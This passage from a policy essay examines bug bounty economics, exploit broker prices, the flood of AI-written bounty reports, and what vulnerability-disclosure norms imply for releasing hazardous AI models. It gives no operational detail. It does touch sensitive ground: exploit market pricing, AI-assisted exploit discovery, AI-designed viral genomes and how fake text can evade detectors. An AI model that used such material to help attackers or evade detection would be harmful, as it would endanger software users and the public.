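By this measure, the payoff at the tenth flaw is only a little over a third of the payoff at the first. When Maillart and colleagues counted a researcher's discoveries across all programs, the exponents were 1.24 and −1.05, so the payoff rose slowly, as k^0.19. It therefore makes sense for researchers to keep switching programs. In the simplest version of their analysis, every new program launched in a given month reduced the reports to each existing program by about 1.2. A vendor does better to recruit new researchers than to seek more reports from the same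 ones, and it competes with every other vendor for their attention.

None of these figures measures how many attacks the programs prevented. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Firefox and Chromium (the open-source project behind Chrome), comes closer. It found that outside hunters, internal teams and attackers tended to discover different types of flaws. Hunters therefore find flaws that employees miss, but many of the flaws they report may not be ones attackers would have used.

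### What brokers pay for the same flaws

Exploit brokers also buy flaws from independent researchers, but they sell them to governments and private clients without telling the vendor. *Edge Under Siege*, by ZDI's current owner, TrendAI, compares the prices published by Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, with prizes from recent Pwn2Own contests, where ZDI buys the winning exploits and passes them to vendors. For the iPhone, the table uses Apple's own bounty for the same kind of attack instead of a Pwn2Own prize.

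| Kind of exploit | Offer that leads to a patch | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner | up to $2 million (Apple) | $5–7 million |
| Takes over a desktop computer through Chrome | $85,000–200,000 (Pwn2Own) | $1.5 million |
| Escapes from a VMware virtual machine | $150,000–250,000 (Pwn2Own) | $500,000 |
| Gives an intruder fuller control of Windows | $30,000–90,000 (Pwn2Own) | $100,000 |
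| Takes over a home router | $3,000–25,000 (Pwn2Own) | $50,000 |

These figures are offers rather than records of sales. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks brokers' price lists well below leaked invoices as evidence, and advertising a huge sum costs a broker little and attracts attention. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, may have been seeking attention when it offered $20 million for phone exploits in 2023. SecurityWeek noted that its rivals' lists stopped at $3 million at the time. One of the better-documented payments is the $900,000 that the firm Azimuth received for getting into the iPhone of an attacker in San Bernardino, California.

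Brokers outbid vendors for most kinds of flaw, even if actual sales fetch half the listed prices. Apple is a partial exception. In October 2025 it doubled its top award to $2 million and said that bonuses, such as those for defeating the iPhone's strictest security mode, could take the total above $5 million, which overlaps with Crowdfense's range. Few vendors have that much money, and a vendor has to pay for every serious flaw reported, while a broker's client may need only one that works.

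But Adamski pointed out that the underground market, unlike a bounty program, pays for a working exploit and for exclusivity. A finder who sells there has to do much more work and, in Adamski's words, may have to be "a little ethically compromised". Dai Zovi thought selling to criminals was also physically dangerous, because some buyers had ties to organized crime. The extra work, the danger and the ethical qualms allow bounty programs to compete while paying much less.

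They also determine whom a bounty can influence. A researcher who wants the most money and doesn't care how the buyer uses the exploit will go to a broker. Bounties mainly influence researchers who have already ruled out selling to brokers and might otherwise publish the flaw or, like Miller, do nothing. Google's experience in 2024 is consistent with this. No other large program raised its rewards in that period, so the newcomers may well have come from other vendors' programs. Nothing in Wang and colleagues' data suggests that Google drew them away from brokers.

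Bounties can still damage the brokers' business without outbidding them. Amini recalled three researchers in different parts of the world sending in the same flaw at about the same time. If one finder sells a flaw to a spy agency and another reports it for $5,000, the agency can't use the flaw against anyone who installs the vendor's patch.

### Three objections and the replies

In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens object that bounties turn security research into piecework. They drew on interviews with hackers, who said they were welcome to find flaws but did not get the job security of the staff who fix them. Whoever runs a program sets the price, judges the report and hears most of the complaints about those decisions. Katie Moussouris, who helped set up bounties for large companies and governments, told Ellis and Bollampalli that bounty work was "the worst gig economy job", because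 a driver who completes a trip at least gets paid.

Yet many of the hackers whom Ellis and Stevens interviewed liked the work. They could choose their hours, some used it to get into the security industry, and the rewards were worth more in countries with low wages. Bugcrowd reports that over 60% of its hackers regard bounties as a full-time occupation. That figure comes from a company that recruits hackers, and it is hard to reconcile with Finifter and colleagues' finding that bounties seldom add up to a salary. The hackers' enthusiasm shows that they do the work willingly, but they still aren't paid for searches that fail.

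A second criticism is that bounties keep flaws secret. In *Report Launch*, the online post announcing *Bounty Everything*, Stevens wrote of an industry that "encloses flaws". A vendor that controls the publication date and faces no deadline has little reason to hurry, as was true when CERT/CC waited for vendors' patches. A hacker who depends on bounties also can't easily defy the company that pays them. Defenders can answer that nobody has to join a program, and that a paid report at least reaches someone who can fix the flaw, unlike Miller's second exploit. This is a good answer when the vendor writes a patch, but otherwise the finder has sold her main means of forcing the vendor to write one, and customers may never hear of the danger.

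Ellis and Stevens's broadest complaint is that a company can use bounties as a substitute for writing secure software. It ships a product full of flaws, pays outsiders to find some, and patches those flaws without correcting the habits that produced them. Ellis and Bollampalli call the result "an illusion of security". They recommend adding a bounty only after a project tests and reviews its code properly. Moussouris agrees that a bounty should catch what those processes miss. A bounty can make matters worse for a project without such processes, because its few developers will spend their time answering reports.

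Ellis and Bollampalli cited curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on a vast number of devices, as an example of a project that was ready for a bounty. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told them in 2024 that the bounty had brought more high-quality reports and had found more flaws than professional audits, at far lower cost, but he shut the bounty down less than two years later.

### When reports became cheap to write

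Bounty programs had always attracted bad reports. Moussouris coined the term "beg bounty" for people who send many trivial reports and hope somebody pays. One manager told Plantin and Hurel that the worst problem was irrelevant reports, many from people who had merely run an automatic scanner. Even at Google, most reports never led to a confirmed flaw.

Language models made the problem much worse because they made reports cheap to write, and bounty programs pay for correct reports but charge nothing for wrong ones. Suppose a program pays $1,000, and a careful report costs a researcher $500 worth of time. She will send it only if she thinks the flaw is at least 50% likely to be real. If a chatbot can write a plausible report for $1, it is worth sending even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. The maintainers can't tell which reports are real without checking them, and at an hour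 each, they would spend about 1,000 hours to find one real flaw. These numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning a larger reward would attract still worse reports, because even less likely ones would be worth sending.

*The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the program, which began in April 2019, would stop on January 31 in an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said a bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Stenberg didn't object to AI itself, and according to the blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

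Too many good reports can also be a problem. On March 27, 2026, the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies that had paid for flaws in open-source projects since 2012, stopped taking submissions. Its notice on HackerOne said that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws and that the balance between finding and fixing them had shifted. The fund had paid 80% of its rewards for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them. Projects that relied on it lost their bounties whether or not they had a problem with bad reports. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* makes clear that the developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, had not chosen to stop offering bounties.

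Larger companies also restricted their bounty programs. In July 2026 GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private program after a surge in AI-written reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty because reviewers could not keep up with the invalid submissions (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google had complained in March about reports of imaginary and trivial flaws, even though it spent much of the year praising AI for finding real ones (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

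Some alternatives to closing a program restrict who can report. A private program invites only hackers whom the vendor already trusts. Node.js had earlier begun to require a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of how often a person's past reports were valid, so people who submit guesses risk losing the ability to report. Both measures save reviewers' time, but they also shut out unknown researchers. Work by Maillart and Wang suggests that much of a bounty's value comes from newcomers.

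Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports but still accepts them. It moved its reporting to GitHub when the bounty ended, then returned to HackerOne within a month, without restoring the rewards, because leaving had been a mistake, as Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026). *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul et al., 2023) found that bounty hunters ranked rewards and the chance to learn highest and reputation near the bottom. People who report flaws to curl now need a motive other than payment from the project, as researchers did before bounties were common.

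## Why did the norm hold among people who distrust authority?

Researchers warned vendors before most bounty programs existed, and projects such as curl still receive reports without paying for them. Money alone therefore can't explain why people who thought software companies were negligent adopted a practice those companies wanted. Other possible causes are the part hackers played in writing the rules, the finder's right to publish, the simplicity of a deadline, good treatment by vendors, and fear of the law. Most of these could have mattered at once, but they imply different reactions from researchers when the terms changed, a vendor behaved badly, or a government stepped in.

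### How many researchers complied?

In *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a survey report from 2016, 92% of researchers said they usually took part in coordinated disclosure by reporting vulnerabilities to the vendor or an intermediary. Another 4% usually published without telling either, and 4% usually told nobody. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, had brought researchers, companies and civil-society groups together in 2015, and one of their working groups surveyed 414 researchers and 285 vendors. About half of the researchers worked independently, so the result doesn't only describe employees of security firms.

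More than a quarter of these researchers had published a flaw because a vendor didn't keep to a timetable, and another 20% had considered it. Most written disclosure policies allow this, so researchers could refuse to defer to vendors without breaking the norm.

The working group recruited people through the press, social media and personal contacts, and warned that most respondents had probably dealt with disclosure before. Microsoft and CERT/CC, which both promote coordinated disclosure, contributed to its work. People who sell exploits had little reason to respond. The 92% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an average.

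The exploit archive that Ruohonen and colleagues searched is better evidence of what finders did. In the 987 cases with usable dates, the median finder published 33 days after contacting the vendor, and few published before making contact. When vendors asked for more time, finders usually agreed. But the sample covers only about 13% of the archive. The other finders may have warned the vendor without recording it, or may not have warned anyone.

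Researchers who reported flaws openly thus usually warned the vendor first. These sources don't show how common this was among everyone who found flaws, because people who keep flaws secret or sell them don't fill in surveys or publish logs.

### People outside the norm

Exploit brokers sell flaws to clients who need the flaws to stay unpatched. Intelligence agencies and military hackers spend millions of dollars in that market, according to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*. Governments also find flaws themselves. The US government decides case by case, through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whether to report a serious flaw to the vendor or keep it for its own operations. Britain, Canada and Australia have published parts of similar procedures (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, *Dragon tails*, 2022).

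Under a Chinese law that took effect in September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its product has two days to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Researchers may not release exploit code, and they may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with both the vendor and the ministry. This resembles coordinated disclosure, since the vendor hears first and the public usually hears after the patch. But researchers can't publish to pressure a vendor that does nothing, and the state learns of the flaw while it can still be used in an attack.

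In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national incident-response center, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. That service also runs its own database, and 151 companies with at least 1,190 researchers supply it with at least 1,955 flaws a year. Cary and Del Rosso think the service almost certainly assesses these flaws for use in attacks.

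The norm spread among people who wanted security flaws fixed or wanted public credit for finding them. It had much less influence on organizations that gained from leaving flaws unfixed, however skilled their staff were.

### The right to publish

People who distrust vendors may still agree to wait before publishing a vulnerability if they can go ahead when a vendor stalls. If this is why the norm held, we would expect researchers to have accepted terms that let them publish without a patch and resisted terms that made them wait for one.

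Researchers were more willing to wait for a patch when the terms limited how long a vendor could stall. They turned to Bugtraq when CERT/CC waited for every patch, and few of them liked Scott Culp's 2001 proposal, which also gave them no way out if a vendor stalled. They did accept RFPolicy and CERT/CC's 45-day rule, which both set such a limit. Much the same community responded to all of these terms within about a decade, so this is the closest the history comes to a controlled comparison, though a loose one, because vendors had also begun to take reports more seriously by 2000.

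Finders kept control over what they published as well as when. Ruohonen and colleagues found no case of a finder agreeing to a vendor's request to omit the exploit code. One finder refused because users needed the code to judge their risk and test their defenses. However, the sample came from an archive of exploits, so it was very unlikely to include a finder who had agreed to withhold one.

Space Rogue, a former member of the L0pht who now works for the security company Semgrep, makes the same distinction between accepting a delay and giving up control. In November 2026 a security firm published a flaw about six hours before the agreed time, while Semgrep was still keeping the secret. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) condemned the firm for breaking a promise it had made freely. But he thinks publishing an unpatched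 flaw is sometimes "exactly what needs to happen" when a vendor refuses to act. He advises anyone who dislikes an embargo to decline it, negotiate another date or set their own deadline.

Bug bounties are the main evidence against this explanation. Most programs let the vendor control publication, and thousands of researchers have accepted that. But they can choose again with each new flaw whether to accept these terms, and they get money or legal protection for doing so. Researchers seem to dislike giving up the right to publish without getting something in return.

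### A deadline anyone can check

A fixed deadline is easy to copy, and anyone can check whether a finder kept to it. If that is why the norm held, researchers should have preferred policies with firm dates, and those policies should have spread ahead of looser ones.

Large organizations such as Google and Anthropic preferred fixed disclosure deadlines. Having announced its deadline in advance protected Google in 2015, when even Microsoft conceded that Project Zero had kept to its own rule. A fixed deadline also spares a team that handles many vulnerability reports the negotiations that Silvanovich wants to end.

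Most individual researchers wanted something looser than a fixed deadline. In the NTIA survey, over nine in ten wanted some deadline for a fix, but only 18% of those who expected a timetable thought vendors should meet it whatever the circumstances. The finders in Ruohonen and colleagues' sample allowed anything from 7 to 90 days and often negotiated. RFPolicy set no date for the patch. Researchers had been warning vendors for years before Project Zero began to enforce a rigid date in 2014, so the fixed deadline can't have created the norm, though it made the norm easier to apply on a large scale.

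### Hackers among the authors

Hackers may also have followed the rules because other hackers had written some of them. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems without relying on the state or the market. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she found that rules tended to last where most of the people bound by them could help change them. If disclosure worked the same way, rules written by hackers should have fared better than similar rules written by vendors.

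RFPolicy is the best example of hackers shaping the norm themselves. Jeff Forristal, the hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy, wrote it, and others copied its terms. By contrast, the Organization for Internet Safety, a coalition of vendors, drew complaints that it had excluded independent finders of vulnerabilities. Matt Goerzen's essay for Slayton and colleagues mentions that even some supporters of the anti-security movement, which opposed publishing vulnerabilities, applauded Forristal, Chris Wysopal and Elias Levy for developing disclosure standards with industry and government.

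But the standard Wysopal submitted to the IETF failed despite his background in the L0pht, and his employer belonged to the vendors' coalition. CERT/CC's 45-day rule lasted even though hackers had once resented the organization. So did the 90-day rule from Project Zero, which is part of one of the world's largest companies and had no mandate to set terms for other vendors. Having hackers help write the rules probably mattered in 2000, when the two sides barely trusted each other, but the content of the rules seems to have mattered more.

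### What vendors gave in return

Researchers may have waited to publish because vendors did their part by replying, writing patches and giving credit. In his 1991 book *Order Without Law*, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson described a similar exchange among cattle ranchers in a Californian county, who settled disputes about stray animals by neighborly custom, mostly without regard to the law. They kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom, and retaliated in measured steps against neighbors who didn't cooperate. Ellickson thought such norms arise in close-knit groups, whose members expect to deal with one another again and hear about one another's conduct. A researcher who followed similar norms would treat each vendor as it had treated her, and might take less care with vendors she didn't know.

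The NTIA survey supports the first part. In return for a report, 70% of researchers expected the vendor to keep in touch, 53% expected credit and only 15% expected money. Those who went public generally did so out of frustration, mostly over poor communication. Ruohonen and colleagues also found people who, after bad experiences with particular vendors, now published flaws in those vendors' products immediately.

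A recent dispute follows the same pattern. In the spring of 2026, a researcher known as Nightmare-Eclipse published six unpatched Windows flaws with exploit code and without warning Microsoft. Attackers later used three of the flaws. Paganini's *Microsoft Calls the Zero-Day Dumps Irresponsible. The Researcher Says Microsoft Started It* (2026) reports that the researcher accused Microsoft of ignoring them first. Microsoft responded by reaffirming its support for coordinated disclosure, CPO Magazine reported. The researcher then released two more exploits, which Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's bug-hunting nemesis extends vendetta with more zero-day attacks* (2026) describes as part of a long-running feud. Whether or not the accusation is fair, the researcher justified breaking the norm by saying that Microsoft had broken it first.

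Yet vendors often failed to reciprocate, and most researchers kept reporting anyway. In the survey, 95% expected the vendor to tell them when it had fixed the flaw, but only 58% were told. More than half found the process frustrating, although many also had good experiences. Only 4% habitually published first, far fewer than would have if researchers had cooperated only with vendors that treated them well. They may have kept reporting partly because they could still publish if a vendor let them down, which made it safer to deal with vendors they didn't trust.

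Some people also break the norm without a grievance. In June 2026 a researcher using the name "bikini" began posting exploits for more than 30 flaws in open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the VLC media player, without warning the maintainers. Attackers were soon using one of the flaws. Bikini had found them with the help of OpenAI's models and had gone through coordinated disclosure before. In *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* (Poireault, 2026), they said that working exploits for current software were the best way to teach people and draw them into the field. The release is hard to explain as retaliation, but it fits Ellickson's point about strangers. A pseudonymous person who can find flaws in dozens of projects with an AI model may never need the goodwill of any one maintainer.

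Companies that receive early warnings have more to lose by breaking an embargo than independent finders do. Space Rogue expects researchers to stop giving early warnings to firms that break embargoes, which would leave those firms unable to prepare their customers for the next serious flaw. That penalty means little to a finder, who already knows about the flaw.

### Fear of the law

The survey suggests that legal risk discouraged researchers from working with vendors, so it probably doesn't explain why they cooperated. About 60% of researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. A researcher who reports a flaw to a company reveals who she is and what she did to its product, whereas someone who posts anonymously is harder to sue. Cisco's suit against Michael Lynn silenced him, but it also led other hackers to try to reproduce his method.

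China's 2021 law provides a rough test of how legislation affects disclosure. Scott and colleagues counted how often several major suppliers credited Chinese organizations with finding flaws before and after key dates in the law's history. They found no significant change at Apple, VMware or Red Hat. Microsoft's credits to Chinese organizations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July, the month a draft of the rules appeared. Almost all of the decline came from one company, Qihoo 360, whose total was 691 before that July and 11 afterward. The US government had placed trade restrictions on Qihoo in June, and Scott and colleagues think those restrictions are the more likely cause.

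The data are noisy and cover less than a year after the law took effect. Credits without a named organization also rose as Qihoo's fell, so some reporting may have continued without the company's name. Credits also measure how often people report flaws, not how long they wait to publish. Still, a national law with penalties had little visible effect on reports to foreign vendors.

One Chinese company got into trouble after an employee followed the norm. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of a great many programs, to the foundation that maintains it. Researchers elsewhere would have expected him to do this. The ministry later suspended Alibaba's cloud division from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not told it promptly. The ministry may have based the suspension on Alibaba's contract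 rather than the new law.

The law has probably supported the norm more by protecting people than by punishing them. Goerzen lists legal safe harbor for research, respectability, and steady pay among the things that drew hackers into the security industry.

### Did jobs change minds or only the membership?

Professional careers could have produced the norm in two ways. Hackers who took jobs may have come to see disclosure as their employers did. Or hackers' views may have changed little, while those who disagreed were no longer considered security researchers.

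Several careers suggest that people did change. Goerzen and Coleman think that hackers who entered the industry in the 2000s "lost their oppositional edge". By 2001 Levy, Bugtraq's moderator, was helping develop a policy of telling vendors first, and Wysopal did something similar after leaving the L0pht. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 1998 that professions help turn a new norm into a habit, because training teaches members what to value. If this had happened fully in security, researchers would by now delay publication out of habit.

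But the habit of warning vendors is older than most of the security jobs. Many Bugtraq posters did so in the 1990s, and hackers published notice periods in 1999, before large software companies were hiring many of them. Some people, such as David Litchfield after the Slammer worm, had reasons unrelated to work. Space Rogue has worked in the industry for years and still defends publishing a flaw when the vendor stalls, which suggests that a job need not change a hacker's mind about who should have the final say on disclosure.

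There is also good evidence that the membership changed. In the early 1990s, prominent computer scientists compared hiring hackers to hiring burglars as bank guards. Hackers who wanted work had to distinguish themselves from criminals, and according to Goerzen and Coleman they did so partly by popularizing the labels white, gray and black hat. Hackers who refused to go along used the same labels as insults. One group in the anti-security movement defined a white hat as anyone who helped the security industry, for example by posting bugs.

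The argument was partly over who deserved to be heard. In July 2002 a hacker called Gweeds told a conference in New York that colleagues who joined the security industry were extending the reach of the police state. The Register covered his talk favorably. Goerzen's essay for Slayton and colleagues recounts that hackers who were moving into the industry then wrote to The Register, accusing it of rewarding antisocial people with attention. Once employers, conferences and reporters treated one side as the researchers and the other as troublemakers, a survey of researchers was bound to find that most of them cooperated.

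Separating the two effects would require comparing the same people's disclosures before and after they took jobs. The survey was conducted only once, and Ruohonen and colleagues did not record finders' employment. On the evidence available, jobs probably affected who counted as a researcher more than what researchers believed about vendors. Jobs may also have made people more patient, since employees have an income while they wait and could damage their reputations by disclosing early. Pay for individual reports explains less, because few respondents expected any.

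### Ranking the causes

The norm held mainly because researchers kept the right to publish. That right explains why they accepted some delays and rejected others, and why they kept reporting to vendors that often let them down. The second most important reason was reciprocity by vendors, which helps explain why the same researcher would wait for one company but not another. Jobs and money mattered less. They kept people in the field and pushed dissenters to its edge, but many researchers were already warning vendors before the jobs and money arrived.

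Hackers' role in writing the rules ranks fourth, because it helped at the start but later rules worked without it. The fixed deadline ranks fifth, though it could rank higher as AI models produce more reports than people can negotiate over. Legal punishment ranks last, and may on balance have discouraged reporting.

The ranking is more certain at the top and bottom than in the middle. Between 2000 and 2002, hackers and CERT/CC wrote their rules, worms made careless publication more damaging, and Microsoft began hiring its critics. There is no comparison case, so nobody can say how the norm would have fared if one of these had been missing. The ranking also leaves out conscience. Many researchers probably waited because they did not want strangers to get hurt, but people who waited for other reasons would claim the same motive, so there is no good way to measure the influence of conscience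 from the record.

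## Which parts of the norm fit a hazardous model release?

Security researchers agreed to delay publication largely because they could still publish eventually. Publishing a software flaw also usually leads to a fix, while publishing a hazardous AI model may not. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out when releasing dangerous knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both OpenAI and its critics used the language of vulnerability disclosure. In their view, AI researchers had borrowed the conclusions of the security debate without checking whether its assumptions held for AI.

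### Who benefits from publication

Publication does little harm if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, either by working it out themselves or by hearing it from one another. It also does little harm if they can't use it, perhaps because they don't follow research or lack the equipment and skills it requires. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expect publication to be most useful to people who can apply the knowledge but not discover it, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone".

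Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would like to misuse a new capability. Fifty could develop it themselves, and 700 couldn't use it even if they read the paper. Publication would enable the other 250. If the researchers also release an easy-to-use program that automates the process, many of the 700 may be able to misuse the capability too. Releasing a model's weights especially helps another group, the people who could use the model but can't afford to train it.

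Researchers often defend publication by arguing that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set that argument aside and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible way to design a norm, because a norm works only if most people follow it. It helps a developer less if they know that a competitor will release an equivalent model next month regardless, because waiting alone would then protect people for a month at most.

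Defenders gain little from a publication if they already knew its contents or can't act on them. Their gain also depends on how many people will work on a defense, whether any defense can succeed, and what it costs to put one in place everywhere. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze described how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. Owners learned of a real weakness, but they could fully fix it only by giving up master keys and changing the locks by hand. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible. He came from computer security, where a vendor can often send a repair to every customer over the internet.

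Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with potential for misuse would reduce security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only deliberate misuse and protection against it. Publication also contributes to science and economic growth, so a release that reduces security could still do more good than harm.

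### Three capabilities compared

The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's questions to three things an AI model might help people do. They wrote before models were good at finding software flaws, so the first column relies more on later experience.

| | Building software exploits | Imitating voices or text | Biological design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Skilled ones can already do it | Mostly, since tools are widely available | Few have the expertise |
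| Can they use it? | Yes, though an attack takes several steps | Yes, with little skill | Only with laboratory skills and materials |
| Who will work on a defense? | Vendors, maintainers, security firms | Online platforms, banks, phone companies | Governments, vaccine makers, DNA suppliers |
| Does a defense exist? | Usually a patch for each flaw | Only partial ones | For some threats |
| What does it cost to spread? | Little where software updates itself | A great deal, because people must change their habits | Little for screening software, a great deal for vaccines |

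The ability to build exploits is closest to the security case because defenders can also use it to make repairs. If the vendor of the law firms' upload program could run a new model on its code before the model's public release, it might find the file-name flaw and release a patch before criminals could look for it. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it.

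The comparison is imperfect even for a model that finds software flaws. Its developer would be releasing a way to find flaws in any program, including programs that nobody has written yet. The developer could never list every vendor to warn, and abandoned software has no vendor. An embargo on a single flaw can end once the vendor releases a patch, but an embargo on the model would have to last until vendors had fixed most of the flaws it could find.

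Imitation fits the comparison much less well. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case in which criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone. The weakness was people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. A company can require its staff to call back before sending money, but this reduces the impact of the weakness without removing it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) calls such a measure a mitigation.

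Software that recognizes AI-generated speech and text would help, but attackers can train their own systems to evade it. In 2019, University of Washington researchers tested Grover, a model that both wrote and detected fake news. When they discarded every article its detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many of them. Checking telephone calls would also mean monitoring them, and the software would flag some ordinary conversations as fake.

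Most of this reasoning dates from 2019 and 2020. Saxe points out that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for several years, yet attackers have not completely transformed their operations with them. Perhaps ordinary deception already worked well enough. If so, the lack of a patch has mattered less than Shevlane and Dafoe feared, although the tools would still have helped criminals imitate voices without any skill.

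Biological design could do the most damage, and defenses against it are uneven. Some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, so learning more about how to make a pathogen may not help defenders stop it. But an attacker with a design still needs materials and laboratory work, which gives defenders chances to intervene. In September 2025 researchers published the first working genomes written entirely by AI, for a virus that infects bacteria. According to *ADAPT*, a proposal for detecting AI-designed pathogens, these genomes resemble natural ones closely enough for existing screening to recognize them, but they show where the technology is heading.

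### When publication is itself the hazard

Coordinated disclosure delays publication but does not forbid it. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, however, it may never be right to publish its weights, and experience with 45-day and 90-day deadlines does not help a developer decide whether that is the case.

The threat to publish also loses its purpose when no patch can end the danger. Suppose a developer tells the world's banks it will release a voice-imitating model in 90 days. Some banks will prepare, but no bank can protect another bank's customers. If many banks are still unprepared on day 90, releasing the model would cause the harm the warning was meant to prevent.

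In the 1990s, publishing a software flaw also proved that it was real when vendors called it theoretical. A developer can prove that a model is dangerous without releasing the weights, by publishing test results or letting outsiders try the model on its servers. It is harder for someone who finds a software flaw to prove it safely, because even a vague description may tell a skilled attacker where to look.

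Downloaded weights keep working, but a hacking model, like a published exploit, becomes less dangerous over time if vendors fix the flaws it could find. Voice-imitation models don't become less dangerous in this way, because people keep trusting familiar voices.

In vulnerability disclosure, finders and vendors usually want different things and each restrains the other, but a model developer decides alone and gains users and prestige by releasing. Rowan Zellers, who worked on Grover, acknowledged this in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). The team had checked every researcher who applied for its largest model and had shared it with more than 30 research groups. But it had made up the rules in what Zellers called "a completely unilateral way", and another group with a bigger model might choose different ones.

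The software company Salesforce tried to involve outsiders that September, when it released CTRL, then the largest public language model. *CTRL* (2019), the paper introducing it, describes a prerelease review by experts at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. The team also considered how people might misuse the model and attached a code of conduct, which it admitted had no legal force. The team asked users to explain by email how they were using CTRL. These measures brought in other opinions, but Salesforce still decided whether to release the model, and a malicious user could ignore both the code and the request for an email.

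### The case for open weights, and the replies

Supporters of open release in 2019 argued that attackers would get these models anyway. Zellers wrote that training the largest Grover model cost $35,000, which a serious propagandist could easily afford. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delayed publication by only about a month, while OpenAI had held GPT-2 back for several months.

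Shevlane and Dafoe replied that this considers only the most capable attackers. A government that spreads propaganda may employ its own AI researchers, but many other people who would misuse a text generator don't. Training costs have also risen. Almost any organization could have paid to train Grover, but very few can pay to train today's leading models, so withholding one now keeps it from more people, at least until somebody publishes an equivalent.

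Supporters of openness also argued that defenders need the models. Security researchers study the attacks that an adversary might use, a practice called threat modeling, and Zellers thought that research on fake news required a strong generator for the same reason. Grover could recognize its own articles with 92–97% accuracy and GPT-2's with 96%. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, had first criticized OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released CTRL, he conceded that they were and treated the danger as a reason for openness. He wrote in Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* that researchers need access to the tools to guard against malicious uses, as in information security.

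Technology companies now make much the same case. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, has 235 signatories, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The companies admit that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They also expect outsiders to find weaknesses in open models and strengthen the safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. But attackers, unlike the users of that software, have no reason to install the improved version.

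Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He denied that his company had ever sought a ban on such models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Li Daili (2026) of the Chinese technology site IT168 reported that he did not accept that wider access automatically gives defenders the advantage. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports him on that point. Defenders benefit from access when they can use it to build a defense. They can often do this for software, but much less often for voice fraud.

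Both sides in this exchange have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which lose customers to free alternatives, and many of the signatories build products on open models. But Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, also signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The companies' positions are therefore hard to explain by business interests alone.

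Much of the benefit to defenders doesn't require open weights. Saxe wants American companies to release more open-weight models, but he also wants the best hacking abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He expects attackers to avoid models whose owners can watch them and cut them off. If he is right, a publicly available closed model would help defenders far more than attackers. In 2019 Zellers rejected a similar compromise, letting researchers query a model without seeing its weights, because he thought it would either fail to prevent misuse or hinder research. Some companies also won't send their data to a supplier or depend on one. Giving defenders the weights privately, as the Grover team did, partly answers this objection, but any recipient could leak them.

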